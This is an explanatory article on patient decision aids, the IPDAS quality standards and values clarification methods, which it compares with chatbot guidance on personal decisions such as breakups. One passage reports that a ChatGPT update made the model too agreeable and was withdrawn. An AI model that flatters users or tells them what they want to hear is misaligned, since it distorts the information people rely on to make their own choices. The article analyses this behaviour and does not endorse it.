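# Patient decision aids and values clarification as models for AI moral advice

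## Shared decision making and the personal questions people bring to chatbots

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website for someone who faces a medical choice. It states the decision, sets out the options with their benefits and harms, and helps the user see which of these matter most to them. Researchers have tested such aids in more than 200 randomised trials, on decisions ranging from cancer screening to joint replacement. The aids are one tool for shared decision making, in which the clinician explains the evidence, the patient explains what matters to them, and they choose together.

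Outside medicine, people now ask chatbots personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner, take a job in another city or move a parent into a care home. Some conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, are requests for this kind of guidance. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described how its chatbot should handle such questions, and the approach it describes looks a good deal like a decision aid.

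### From "doctor knows best" to shared decisions

In the older arrangement, doctors chose the treatment because they knew which one worked best. This reasoning is sound if "best" is a purely technical matter, but often it isn't. A trial can show that one treatment relieves pain better than another, but the patient also has to live with the recovery time, the side effects, the cost and the risk of complications. No trial can determine how much risk the relief is worth to a particular person.

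Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, argue that clinicians should give a major role to "informed preferences" instead of letting scientific consensus about effectiveness guide the decision. Informed preferences are what matters to patients and families once they understand the options. In their view, a good decision needs both the clinician's expertise in medicine and the patient's expertise in his or her own life and priorities. They also predict that future generations of patients will not tolerate important decisions being made unless they understand the main trade-offs.

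One objection to shared decision making is that choice can be a burden. Some patients become anxious when they hear that there are alternatives, and worry that the doctor is about to leave them to decide alone. Elwyn and colleagues reply that shared decision making relieves this worry rather than causing it, because it takes account of how much involvement a patient wants; someone may want to know the options without taking full responsibility for choosing. The reply seems right, but it depends on the clinician staying involved. It would not obviously apply to a tool that presented the options and gave no further help.

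According to the same paper, many clinicians in 2017 still found shared decision making hard to do, and most healthcare systems did not treat it as the standard of care. Clinicians cited lack of time, poor fit with their workflow and a shortage of information written for patients. Elwyn and colleagues thought the clinicians' own attitudes were the harder problem.

### Decisions that depend on the patient

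Shared decision making matters most for preference-sensitive decisions, in which well-informed people may reasonably choose differently because they value the outcomes differently. For someone with a badly worn knee, replacing the joint will probably relieve more pain than exercise and painkillers will. But it also means an operation, weeks or months of rehabilitation, a small risk of infection or a blood clot, and an artificial joint that may one day need replacing. A retired walker who has had to give up the hills may want the operation as soon as possible, while a self-employed plasterer with the same X-ray may want to put it off for years because he can't afford three months off work. Both understand the options, and a surgeon could not tell from the X-ray alone which of them should have the operation.

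Many medical decisions are not like this. A patient with bacterial meningitis needs antibiotics quickly, and a long discussion of what matters to the patient would be a mistake. Elwyn and colleagues say that sharing a decision is easier when the options are reasonable and careful deliberation is ethically appropriate. They add that people disagree about how common such situations are, and that the answer depends partly on how much importance one gives to individual preferences. So the label "preference-sensitive" is not a purely medical finding, because whoever applies it has already judged that more than one option is acceptable.

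Researchers in this field use "values" to mean whatever matters to a person in a given decision, from a view of one side effect to a religious commitment. The plasterer's need to keep earning is a value in this sense. Values clarification is the process of sorting out these values.

### How a consultation runs

Doctors with little time need more than an instruction to share decisions with patients. In 2012 Glyn Elwyn, a researcher on doctor–patient communication, and several colleagues published a short model of the steps, meant as a practical way to train clinicians in busy teams. It divided the conversation into choice talk, option talk and decision talk. Users complained that the first two names sounded too alike, and that the model left out patients' goals and the explanation of risk. The 2017 revision replaced choice talk with team talk, and gave each stage a set of tasks and a sample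 phrase.

**Team talk** comes first. The clinician tells the patient that there is a choice, offers support in making it, and asks about the patient's goals. The suggested opening is "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best." With the knee patient, the doctor explains at this stage that surgery is one option, not the automatic next step, and asks what the patient most wants to be able to do. The doctor asks about goals this early because they affect which options are worth comparing. The people whom Elwyn and colleagues consulted disagreed about the word "team", and some doubted that patients think of themselves as members of a team of health professionals. Elwyn and colleagues kept the word because nothing else conveyed so briefly that the patient would not be alone.

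In **option talk**, the clinician compares the alternatives with the patient ("Let's compare the possible options") and explains the chances of benefit and harm in a form the patient can follow. An earlier draft of the model called this task communicating risk. The wording became "discuss harms and benefits" after several respondents objected that the earlier phrase would not make people think of benefits.

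In **decision talk**, the clinician asks for the patient's view by saying, "Tell me what matters most to you for this decision." The aim is a choice that reflects informed preferences rather than the patient's initial ones. Our knee patient may have arrived set on surgery because it went well for a neighbour, then learned about the rehabilitation and realised that it would fall in the one season when work is plentiful. Or the patient may still want surgery just as much, but now for reasons that apply to his or her own case.

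Doctors can give their opinion in shared decision making. In the model, the clinician's experience and expertise guide the decision. Elwyn and colleagues want clinicians to stop recommending treatments without considering how they fit with what matters to the patient. A doctor who says "given what you've told me about your work, I would wait" is still sharing the decision.

The three talks also don't have to run in order. Doctors were shown a linear diagram and a looser one, and 57% of those who had a preference chose the looser one. Elwyn and colleagues adopted it, with numbers to show the usual order. They also note that patients often need more than one visit so that they have time to think.

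The support for this model comes from consultation. Nineteen specialists commented on a draft, and 153 people completed an online survey, only seven of whom gave their role as patient. A late version was reviewed by 316 doctors in Britain and the United States, 22% of those invited. Of those doctors, 67% agreed that the model was easy to understand and 59% that it could be helpful in practice. These figures are decent evidence that doctors can understand the model, but the consultation did not test whether patients choose better when doctors use it. The steps have lasted, though. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) defines shared decision making in much the same sequence: patient and professional recognize that there is a choice to make, compare the reasonable options, discuss the consequences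 that matter, and settle on a plan that fits the patient's informed preferences.

### What a decision aid is, and what it is not

A decision aid puts part of that conversation into a form that a patient can read, watch or click through. The standard account comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, the 2024 update of a review first published in 2003, sets three minimum requirements: an aid must make the decision explicit, provide evidence-based information about the options and their benefits and harms, and help people clarify how they value the features on which the options differ. The options include making no change, so an aid for the knee patient should have a separate column for the benefits and harms of carrying on as before.

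An ordinary information leaflet usually does only part of the second job. It may explain what a knee replacement involves and when to take off the dressing, but it need not mention that there is a decision to make, and it contains no questions for the reader. In the trials that Cochrane reviewed, general information of this sort counted as usual care, the baseline for judging decision aids.

A patient signs a consent form after someone has chosen the treatment. The form records that the patient agrees to the treatment and knows its main risks. A patient can sign with full understanding and still never have considered whether a different option would have suited them better.

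A recommendation names the option that someone thinks is best. A decision aid is meant to be non-directive, meaning that it does not steer the user towards an option. When a decision is preference-sensitive, two people may use the same aid properly and make opposite choices, and the aid will still have worked. The doctor is not bound by this restriction and may well recommend an option afterwards.

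Cochrane describes decision aids as a supplement to the consultation, not a replacement for it. Elwyn and colleagues say that decision aids fit naturally into option talk, although the values clarification in an aid has at least as much to do with decision talk. Some patients use an aid to prepare for the consultation, while others go through one with the clinician. Either way, there is normally someone who can notice that the patient has misread a number or that an option is unsuitable for them.

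Decision aids can also be checked against an international list of quality criteria, the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), and many have been tested in trials. Cochrane's reviewers found 209 trials published up to March 2022, covering 71 different decisions and 107,698 participants.

### The same outline in a chatbot

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT should not tell a user whether to break up with a boyfriend. Its job with such a question is to help the user reach an answer, by asking questions and "weighing pros and cons". OpenAI called this approach "guiding—not deciding" and said that new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon.

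The post was partly a response to an update earlier that year that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. Its answers sometimes sounded nice rather than being helpful, and OpenAI withdrew the update. This tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear is usually called sycophancy. It makes a verdict on somebody's relationship especially doubtful, since the verdict may just reflect how the user told the story.

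OpenAI's fuller account of how its models should behave is the Model Spec, a public document that the company revises from time to time. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already included the aims of maximising users' autonomy, avoiding paternalism (deciding for people for their own good) and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. A revision of 29 October 2026 went further and organised the whole document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI explains another, faithfulness to human intent, as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Either phrase could also describe the purpose of a patient decision aid.

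The revised Spec also addresses a problem that any such helper faces. A model that only follows instructions literally, or seeks the user's immediate approval, will fail people when they most need help, but one that privately works out what someone "really" wants and acts on it has taken the decision away from them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's answer at length. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. It can then raise those points and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret.

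Di Palma and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for hospitals. They argue that a prediction estimates what is likely to happen under given conditions, while shared decision making is for deciding what should be done when the consequences matter differently to different patients. In their view, software may suggest priorities or prompt questions, but it must not replace the patient's own account while the patient can give one. They base this proposal on a synthesis of 21 sources and say it still needs testing with patients.

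Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the revised Spec is similar in philosophy to the old one. His main new complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so give little guidance for hard cases. If he is right, that is a real weakness here. Almost everyone agrees that pausing over an angry email is worthwhile. The breakup question is harder, because the user may have thought about it for months and may now want an opinion.

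The Spec is looser on that point than both the August 2025 statement and a decision aid. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that the model may take a side when asked, though it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. So a user who has been through the pros and cons and then asks for a verdict may well get one. A printed leaflet cannot give a verdict, and a doctor who agreed to give one would have examined the patient first.

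Together, OpenAI's statements describe the outline of a decision aid. The user faces a decision, the options have good and bad sides, questions bring out what matters to the user, and the user makes the choice. But "weighing pros and cons" is ambiguous on a point where decision aids are careful. It could mean that the chatbot lists the pros and cons and the user weighs them, as with a decision aid, or that the chatbot weighs them itself, which comes close to a recommendation.

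The August 2025 post sets no criteria for a good answer to the breakup question and reports no trial of whether people who get answers of the kind it outlines choose better, or regret less, than people who don't. It mentions work with more than 90 physicians on rubrics for judging complex conversations, but this work appears under the heading of medical expertise and concerns critical moments such as signs of mental distress. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully reflect the 2026 Spec, as it said of the 2025 version.

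The medical methods were not designed for this purpose, either. Nobody can give the user a table of outcomes for breakups like the one for knees, there is usually no clinician to catch a mistake, and the boyfriend also has a stake in the decision. The question is therefore which parts of the medical method apply to the personal and ethical decisions people bring to chatbots, and what evidence supports applying them.

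## What the international standards require of a decision aid

The IPDAS criteria cover what a decision aid should contain and how its developers should make it. Volk, Lewis and colleagues published the latest version, *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, in June 2026. It has 71 criteria in three tiers. Seven qualifying criteria determine whether a tool counts as a decision aid, ten essential criteria are meant to reduce biased decisions, and 54 enhancing criteria describe desirable but optional improvements.

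### Why researchers wanted standards

By 2003 there was evidence that decision aids could change which treatments people had. *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) gives the example of hysterectomies and operations for slipped discs, which became less common when patients knew about the non-surgical options. Researchers thought this a good result if the aid was unbiased and the change reduced differences in how doctors practised. But a biased aid could presumably increase the number of operations, and there were no common rules for telling biased aids from unbiased ones.

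Hundreds of aids also existed or were being developed, and people had trouble judging which were reliable, according to *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* (Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues, 2013). Researchers set up the IPDAS Collaboration at a conference in Swansea, Wales, in September 2003 to agree on standards. It is a volunteer group with no formal tie to any professional society.

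The Collaboration chose twelve aspects of quality, including balance, plain language and conflicts of interest, and assigned each to a working group. The groups summarised the theory and evidence on their topics and drafted criteria, which the Collaboration then put to a vote.

### How the vote worked, and what it can show

The vote was a Delphi process, a structured way of collecting expert judgement when the evidence is incomplete. In the classical form that *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* (Niederberger and Spranger, 2020) describes, experts fill in a standard questionnaire anonymously. The organisers calculate the group's answer and send it to the experts, who then answer again and may change their minds. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a junior nurse has no reason to defer to a famous professor.

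*Developing a quality criteria framework for patient decision aids* (2006) reports that the organisers invited 212 people, of whom 122 took part in the first round: 77 researchers, 21 patients, 14 policy makers and 10 practitioners. They rated the importance of 80 criteria from 1 to 9. In the second round, 104 of them saw the first-round results and rated the 80 criteria again, along with three new ones. The instructions on the ballot, the IPDAS Collaboration's *IPDAS Second Round*, were to judge how important each criterion was and ignore how feasible it would be. The organisers weighted the results so that the researchers' ratings would not dominate, and kept any criterion with a median rating of at least 7.

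The voters kept 74 of the 83 criteria. They were least convinced by the criteria about patient stories, keeping two of the five. Volk and colleagues attribute this largely to doubt about whether stories help readers or bias them.

A vote like this can show that people in different jobs and countries agree that a criterion matters, but not that patients choose better when a tool meets it. Niederberger and Spranger cite US guidance that ranks Delphi studies lowest as evidence about cause and effect. They add that different groups of experts reach different judgements, and that the result is only as good as the information the experts have. Shang, in *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, notes continuing disputes about who counts as an expert, how many experts a panel needs and how much agreement amounts to consensus.

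The 2006 vote had some connection to the evidence. Voters received a half-page summary on each aspect of quality, and they gave their highest ratings where evidence existed. But they rejected only slightly more than one in ten of the criteria they saw. The weighting gave patients more say, but it did not make the 21 who voted representative of patients in general.

### From a long checklist to a minimum

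The 74-item checklist was long, and it recorded whether a tool met each item but not how well. Between 2006 and 2009 the Collaboration turned it into a scoring instrument with 47 items. Elwyn, Durand and Scalia (2016) report in *How to ensure the quality and safety of patient decision aids?* that 30 aids scored from 33 to 82 out of 100 on this instrument. But a hospital can't decide whether to use an aid just from knowing that it scored 58.

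So the Collaboration ran another Delphi vote, this time on the narrower question of whether patients would be at risk of harmful bias if a tool lacked an item or did it badly. A hundred and one people voted in the first round and 87 in the second. A panel of 11 experts then sorted the items, using the votes, the voters' comments and feedback from four trained raters. *Toward Minimum Standards for Certifying Patient Decision Aids* (2014) lists six criteria that a tool must meet to be a decision aid, ten for certification and 28 that strengthen an aid without being necessary. The paper also warns that the criteria cover how people developed the tool and how it supports a choice, so somebody else has to check whether its medical information is correct.

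Version 5.0 keeps the three tiers and revises their contents. *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, in which 202 people from 26 countries voted. The proposed changes came from evidence reviews published in 2021 and from Cochrane's 2024 review of trials. Each change needed 66% agreement in each of the four groups of voters, so a large group of researchers could not outvote the patients. Voters rejected three proposals, including one that every aid should have an expiry date.

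### Seven criteria that define a decision aid

Under version 5.0, a decision aid has to do all of the following:

1. describe the health condition;
2. state the decision explicitly;
3. identify the people it is for;
4. list the options, including "wait and see" where relevant;
5. describe the benefits of the options;
6. describe their harms;
7. ask patients which benefits and harms matter most to them, *or* describe what it is like to experience the consequences.

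Most of these criteria follow from what a decision aid is for. To weigh a choice fairly, people need to know they have one and to see the drawbacks as well as the benefits. The third criterion, which is new, matters because figures for seventy-year-olds with worn knees may be quite wrong for a thirty-year-old footballer, who needs to be able to tell that the aid is meant for someone else.

An aid must include **the option of no change** because a list of treatments alone implies that the patient should have one of them. A detailed comparison of two kinds of knee replacement would be no use to someone who might be better off without either. Other bodies have the same rule, including England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which expects an aid to include "all reasonable alternatives and the option of doing nothing".

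But an aid can include this option and still treat it badly. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, drew the choices in 20 aids as decision trees and found that 12 had branches they never discussed. The aids often grouped several courses of action under "do not take" or "do not do". For the knee patient, not having surgery might mean a serious exercise programme, stronger painkillers, reconsidering surgery next spring, or carrying on as before. These have different consequences, so "no surgery" is too vague a label for them. The standards address part of this problem in their optional tier, where one criterion is that the aid describes how the condition will develop without treatment.

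**The values criterion** contains the word "or", so an aid can meet it without asking the patient anything. For example, the knee leaflet would meet it by saying that for several weeks after the operation you may be unable to drive, will need help with shopping and may sleep badly, because that describes physical and social consequences.

There is a reasonable case for allowing this. Readers who can picture those weeks may realise unprompted that they live alone and the nearest shop is three miles away. Researchers call this an implicit method of values clarification, one that describes the options or invites thought and leaves the rest to the reader. An explicit method makes the user do something, such as rate or rank the features of the options. In version 5.0 an explicit method is a new criterion and only an enhancing one, although researchers have tested such methods in trials.

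*Development of a decision guide to support the elderly in decision making*, which describes how researchers designed a guide for older people choosing where to receive care, lists the previous minimum standards. The only qualifying criterion of this kind was that an aid describe what the consequences are like, and asking patients what mattered to them was optional. Under version 5.0, an aid can qualify either by asking that question or by describing the consequences. This is hard to reconcile with Cochrane's requirement that an aid help people clarify what they value, unless a good description counts as help.

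### Ten criteria against biased decisions

The essential criteria apply only to tools that have already met the qualifying criteria. Three of the ten essential criteria apply only to aids about screening tests. Such an aid must explain what the test measures, what happens after a positive or a negative result, and what can follow if the test finds something that would never have caused trouble. The last requirement is there because patients may not expect this outcome. Screening can find a cancer that would have grown too slowly to do harm, and the patient may then go through treatment and its side effects without benefit.

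This leaves seven criteria for an aid about treatment. Its developers must base it on the best available evidence, cite that evidence, give a date, say how they plan to update the aid, describe how they involved potential users in making it, present the options in a balanced way and disclose who funded it. The criteria on using the best available evidence and describing user involvement are new in version 5.0. Citations, dates and update plans let a reader or a doctor check whether the aid is out of date. They suit a leaflet that thousands of people read in the same form better than a chatbot's answer, which is different each time.

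**Balance** is probably the hardest of the seven to judge. In *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, Abhyankar and colleagues (2013) explain that balance is required because incomplete or slanted information can distort people's view of the risks and benefits, and in the end their preferences. They also found little clarity about what balance is. Only ten of the 40 articles they reviewed reported assessing it, and all ten did so by asking users. Where an aid set the options side by side, between 70% and 96% of users called it balanced. That is a good reason to use a side-by-side layout, which version 5.0 lists as an enhancing criterion. But user ratings are a flawed test of balance, because users can't notice a risk that the developers left out.

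The earlier standards defined balance as equal detail, with similar fonts, order and statistics for each option. A rater can check these features fairly mechanically. The examples in version 5.0 are "neutral, unbiased, non-directive, complete", which is closer to what people mean by balance but harder to score.

Existing aids often fail even the simpler test. *Assessing the quality and communicative aspects of patient decision aids*, a review of aids for early-stage breast cancer, judged 19 of them (90%) to be unbalanced. Nine gave more space to one treatment, and most listed unequal numbers of good and bad features. Unequal lists are not always a fault, since an operation may have more distinct risks than a course of exercise, and padding the shorter list would mislead people. A more serious problem is that only five of the 16 aids with statistics presented them in a similar way for each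 option.

A decision aid must disclose its funding but need not be independent of its funder. A company that makes artificial knees could pay for an aid about knee replacement and meet this criterion by saying so prominently and in plain language. The stricter rules, all optional, are that no funding came from anyone who stands to gain or lose by what patients choose, and that neither the authors nor their institutions stand to gain or lose. A team led by the physician Michael Barry had argued in 2013 for ruling out this kind of commercial funding.

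The voters' decision to stop at disclosure is understandable, because the people who know most about a treatment often have some connection with its makers, and a ban might leave some aids without funding. But disclosure depends on readers knowing what to do with it, and by 2021 nobody had published any research on how the IPDAS disclosure criteria affect patients' decisions. For *Trustworthy Patient Decision Aids* (2016), researchers asked 25 organisations that develop aids about their policies on competing interests. Twelve supplied information, 11 did not reply and two declined. According to Elwyn and colleagues, fewer than a handful of the twelve had strict policies.

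### Optional criteria and the presentation of risk

The 54 enhancing criteria cover everything else that voters thought worthwhile. Some concern readability, such as text that someone with eight years of schooling could follow. Others concern help with deciding, such as a step-by-step method or a list of questions for the doctor. Several concern developers' methods, including watching potential users work with the aid.

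This tier also includes the criteria on evidence that the aid helps patients understand their options, become clear about what matters to them, or choose an option that matches those values. Such evidence is desirable but not required, so an aid can meet all the qualifying and essential criteria even if no one has tested whether it helps patients decide better.

The rules about probabilities are optional too. They are easiest to understand with an example, for which the figures here are invented. Suppose a first draft of the knee leaflet reads:

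> Surgery more than doubles your chance of a good result. Serious infection is rare (1 in 50).

Both sentences may be true, but neither is much help. A chance that more than doubles could have gone from 30 in 100 to 80 in 100, or from 3 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000. "Rare" means different things to different people, and the leaflet gives no period for the infection risk. A version that follows the standards would read more like this:

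> Of 100 people in their sixties with a badly worn knee who have the operation, about 80 have much less pain a year later and about 20 do not. Of 100 similar people who carry on with exercise and painkillers, about 30 have much less pain after a year and about 70 do not. Of the 100 who have the operation, about 2 get a serious infection during that year and about 98 do not. People who do not have the operation do not run this risk.

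The second version replaces "rare" with numbers and specifies the people and time period they apply to. Every figure is out of 100, so the reader can compare 80 with 30, or 30 with 2, without arithmetic. For each outcome, the leaflet gives both the number of people who have it and the number who don't, such as 2 who get an infection and 98 who don't. The two numbers give the same information, but the first may alarm someone who would find the second reassuring.

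To follow the standards further, the developers could add a picture of 100 figures with 80 shaded, and a note that 80 is a best guess and the true number could be anywhere from 70 to 90. Describing the uncertainty around probabilities was a certification criterion in the previous version of the standards, but version 5.0 made it optional.

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide by 14 researchers, concludes that understanding numerical estimates of outcomes gives patients a more accurate view of risk and leads to better-informed decisions. Yet an aid can meet all the essential criteria without containing a single number, probably because there are no good figures for many choices. In version 5.0, the criterion on giving the chances of each outcome applies only "if reliable estimates are available".

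Most developers use numbers. Sixteen of the breast cancer aids included them, and ten of those added pictures. But how well an aid presents numbers is separate from how well it addresses patients' values. In *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension*, one aid received the lowest possible mark on all six items about probabilities and the highest for asking patients what mattered most to them.

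### How existing tools fared

Soon after the minimum standards appeared, *Minimum standards for the certification of patient decision support interventions* (Durand, Witt and colleagues, 2015) applied them to 30 aids from the trials in Cochrane's 2009 review. Twenty-five aids met all the qualifying criteria, but only three met the proposed certification criteria.

The second result is less alarming than it looks, because most of the aids failed for missing information that a developer could usually add in an afternoon, such as who had funded them or how often they would be updated. Omitting the funder still matters to readers, even if it is easy to fix. The raters' average scores also varied considerably, so an aid near the threshold might have passed with one rater and failed with another. Durand and colleagues were also unsure whether the standards suit aids that a doctor and patient use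 together during a consultation, which are short because the doctor can explain what they leave out.

These figures do not show how decision aids would perform under version 5.0. That version no longer requires a statement about uncertainty, which would make it easier to pass, but it does require evidence of user involvement, which some older aids would lack.

### Certification in Washington State and elsewhere

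Washington is the only US state that certifies decision aids. Its Health Care Authority, the agency that buys health care for the state, began accepting applications in April 2016 and uses criteria based on the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS). State law also gives doctors a reason to care whether an aid is certified.

Under Washington State's informed consent law, *RCW 7.70.060*, a patient who signs an ordinary consent form and later claims not to have given informed consent must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true. If the patient signed a statement that they and their doctor shared the decision using a recognised decision aid, they need "clear and convincing evidence", which is much harder to produce. The law names the IPDAS standards as a basis for recognising an aid. Doctors may still use the ordinary form.

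A developer who wants a certificate submits the aid with its supporting documents and pays $3,000, unless the aid is free to the public. Under Washington Health Care Authority's *Patient decision aid (PDA) certification process*, an advisory panel reviews the aid, an outside centre may check the evidence, and the agency's medical director decides. If something is missing, the developer has 60 days to supply it. Washington Health Care Authority's *WSR 21-18-053* (2021) extended the term of a certificate from two years to five because the agency found two years too short.

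The checklist in Washington Health Care Authority's *Application for Patient Decision Aid Certification* (2018) has 23 items, eight of them about tests. It is stricter than version 5.0 in some ways. For instance, developers must report whether an aid's authors stand to gain from patients' choices, and must follow plain-language guidelines. The checklist is just as lenient about values, because an aid need only describe what each option is like. Applicants must also say whether they have evaluated how well patients' choices match their values, but the agency uses the answers "for informational purposes only".

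The Washington Health Care Authority's *Patient decision aids (PDAs)* listed only 31 aids by mid-2025, after nine years of certification. Twenty-four were about end-of-life decisions, such as whether to have resuscitation or a feeding tube, and one was about knee osteoarthritis. The agency lets developers say that a certified aid meets the state's standards, but does not let them say or imply that it is of high quality.

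Other countries use IPDAS with less legal backing. Norway's health department reviews aids against the criteria before putting them on a national website, and national bodies in the Netherlands have formally approved them. In England, NICE helped to pilot an accreditation scheme in 2012, but by 2016 nobody had funded it. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 provided for a national programme of certified aids, but Congress never funded it.

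### Whether the evidence supports the criteria

Once a standard affects lawsuits and purchasing, it matters more whether its criteria are right. One critic of the 2021 evidence reviews, on which version 5.0 draws, has argued that a standard should require something of every developer only if it is known with at least moderate certainty to do more good than harm. According to the critic, many of the reviews did not establish this, and several instead examined what developers usually do or what experts believe works. A mistaken requirement could make decision aids worse, and the critic recommends randomised trials that change one component of an aid at a time.

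This seems right for criteria meant to change how people decide, such as a side-by-side layout or an explicit values exercise. It is less convincing for disclosure. Patients are entitled to know that a manufacturer paid for the leaflet they are reading, even if a trial found that knowing this did not affect their choices.

An older objection applies to the standards as a whole. Elwyn and colleagues report that Hilary Bekker, a medical decision making researcher who later joined the steering committee for version 5.0, argued in 2010 that meeting the IPDAS criteria does not guarantee that an aid helps people decide well. She thought that researchers did not understand which ingredients made an aid effective, and that a fixed checklist might discourage them from finding out.

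## How a values clarification exercise works

Some values clarification exercises are a sheet of paper with two columns, headed "for" and "against". Others are computer programs that take the user through a series of questions and then name the treatment that fits the answers best. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) lists thirteen explicit methods, ranging from a loosely structured conversation to techniques that health economists also use to advise regulators.

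### Six processes an exercise can support

*Clarifying and expressing values* (Pignone, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2012) draws on psychological theories of how people decide to identify six processes that an exercise might help with. Its examples concern early prostate cancer, for which a man may choose surgery, radiotherapy or active surveillance (regular checks, with treatment later if needed).

1. Identifying options. The man realises that surveillance is a possibility as well as surgery and radiotherapy, or he narrows a long list.
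2. Identifying attributes, the features on which the options differ. He learns that treatment can cause impotence or incontinence, and that living with an untreated cancer may make him anxious.
3. Reasoning about options and attributes. He works out that he can switch from surveillance to surgery at any time, but can't switch back.
4. Integrating attributes. He sets his fear of living with cancer against his wish to avoid incontinence.
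5. Comparing options as wholes. He may find that he simply doesn't want an operation, or that he can't stand an approach that feels passive.
6. Retrieving relevant values from memory. A question about sexual function reminds him of something he cares about but hadn't connected with the decision.

The sixth process is less obvious than the others. A man who has just been told he has cancer may think only that life is better than death, and Pignone and colleagues expect that he would probably choose immediate surgery. He may care a great deal about his sex life but not think of it in the week he has to decide.

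An exercise only has to support one of the six. Witteman and colleagues add that it does not have to lead people through careful deliberation or aim at a fully rational choice, since people may not want either in some situations.

Developers have often carried out the first two processes before the user arrives. Of the 61 exercises that Pignone and colleagues reviewed, 85% came after the information section of the decision aid, so the user had already read about the options. *Design Features of Explicit Values Clarification Methods*, a later review of 98 methods, found that most did not let users add their own concerns. This may do little harm in a leaflet about knee problems if the developers have talked to many people who have them. But nobody has drawn up a list of concerns for a daughter who is wondering whether to move her father into a care home, and the first two processes may make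 up most of her work.

### Asking about one attribute at a time

Suppose the knee patient is choosing between surgery and medication with physiotherapy, and that three attributes matter: pain relief, ease of recovery and safety.

**Weighing pros and cons** was the most common method in Pignone and colleagues' review, used in 28 of the 61 exercises. The patient lists the advantages and disadvantages of each option, or marks the ones that matter on a ready-made list. Most versions also have a scale for rating how much each one matters. The method involves no calculation, so the patient has to judge whether, for example, two important points on one side outweigh four lesser ones on the other.

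**Rating** means scoring each attribute's importance by moving a slider or circling a number. For example, *The effectiveness of a web-based decision aid for patients with hip osteoarthritis* describes a plan to have patients rate features of treatment from 0 to 10, including improvement in pain, serious side effects, the length of rehabilitation and the risk of needing a second operation. The ratings can be shown directly to the patient as a chart or used in a further calculation.

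Patients asked to rate how much each outcome matters can give everything a 10. This is a sincere answer, since pain relief, recovery and safety are all very important, but it doesn't help them choose between options with different strengths. *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, a review of trials, makes this criticism and finds more promise in exercises that require people to rank outcomes.

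In **ranking**, the patient orders the attributes from most to least important. This prevents the patient from rating everything a 10, but the list doesn't show how much more one attribute matters than another. Someone who cares slightly more about pain relief than about recovery produces the same list as someone who cares five times as much about pain relief.

**Point allocation** records how much more one attribute matters to the patient than another. The patient divides a budget, usually 100 points, among the attributes, so giving more points to pain relief leaves fewer for recovery or safety. A patient who gives pain relief 60 points, recovery 25 and safety 15 has supplied a complete set of weights. The method assumes that people can express what matters to them in proportions, which is probably manageable for three attributes but difficult for twelve.

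**Best–worst scaling** is more practical for long lists. In *Identification and Prioritization of Important Attributes of Disease-Modifying Drugs in Decision Making*, people with multiple sclerosis saw four or five attributes at a time and picked the most and least important, then repeated this with another selection from the list. An attribute that someone often picks as most important and never as least important ranks near the top. *Implementing clinical guidelines for gestational weight gain care* used the method to study obstacles to good pregnancy care because it prevents people from marking everything as important and doesn't require them to rank every item. In other versions, the user picks the best and worst features of a single treatment, or the best and worst of several treatments.

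In the **analytic hierarchy process**, the user compares attributes two at a time and reports how much more important one is than the other. A program then calculates a weight for each attribute from all the comparisons. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (Van Til, Peay and colleagues, 2026) found the method in nine of the 50 studies it examined. People generally find the comparisons easy, but the number needed grows quickly, from three for three attributes to 45 for ten. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for British public servants, also raises a theoretical objection. When the method is used to score options as well, adding a new option can reverse the order of two others unrelated to it. For example, adding acupuncture could move physiotherapy above surgery for a patient who had preferred surgery.

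### Choosing between whole treatments

Some values clarification methods infer the weights people give to different things from their choices, because people don't usually assign weights themselves. For example, an observer can work out how much someone would pay to avoid a long commute by looking at several of their choices between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby.

In a **discrete choice experiment**, the user picks one of two or more hypothetical treatments, then repeats this with another set. For the knee patient, one treatment might bring a large reduction in pain after three months of rehabilitation, and the other a moderate reduction with no time off work. The next pair might shorten the rehabilitation to six weeks. The designers choose the combinations so that a statistical model can estimate from the choices how much the user will give up on one attribute to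 gain on another. The user usually then gets a chart of how much each attribute counted.

The user never has to give recovery a weight of "25%". But the model assumes that the user's choices follow a reasonably steady pattern, and it requires more choices as the number of attributes grows. Economists often use these experiments to estimate the preferences of a whole population, where one person's careless answers have little effect on the average, but a decision aid has only one person's answers. Ozdemir, Veldwijk and colleagues, in *Unlocking Patient Preferences*, see promise in such methods for individual patients but list complexity, the burden on patients and the relevance of hypothetical scenarios as practical concerns.

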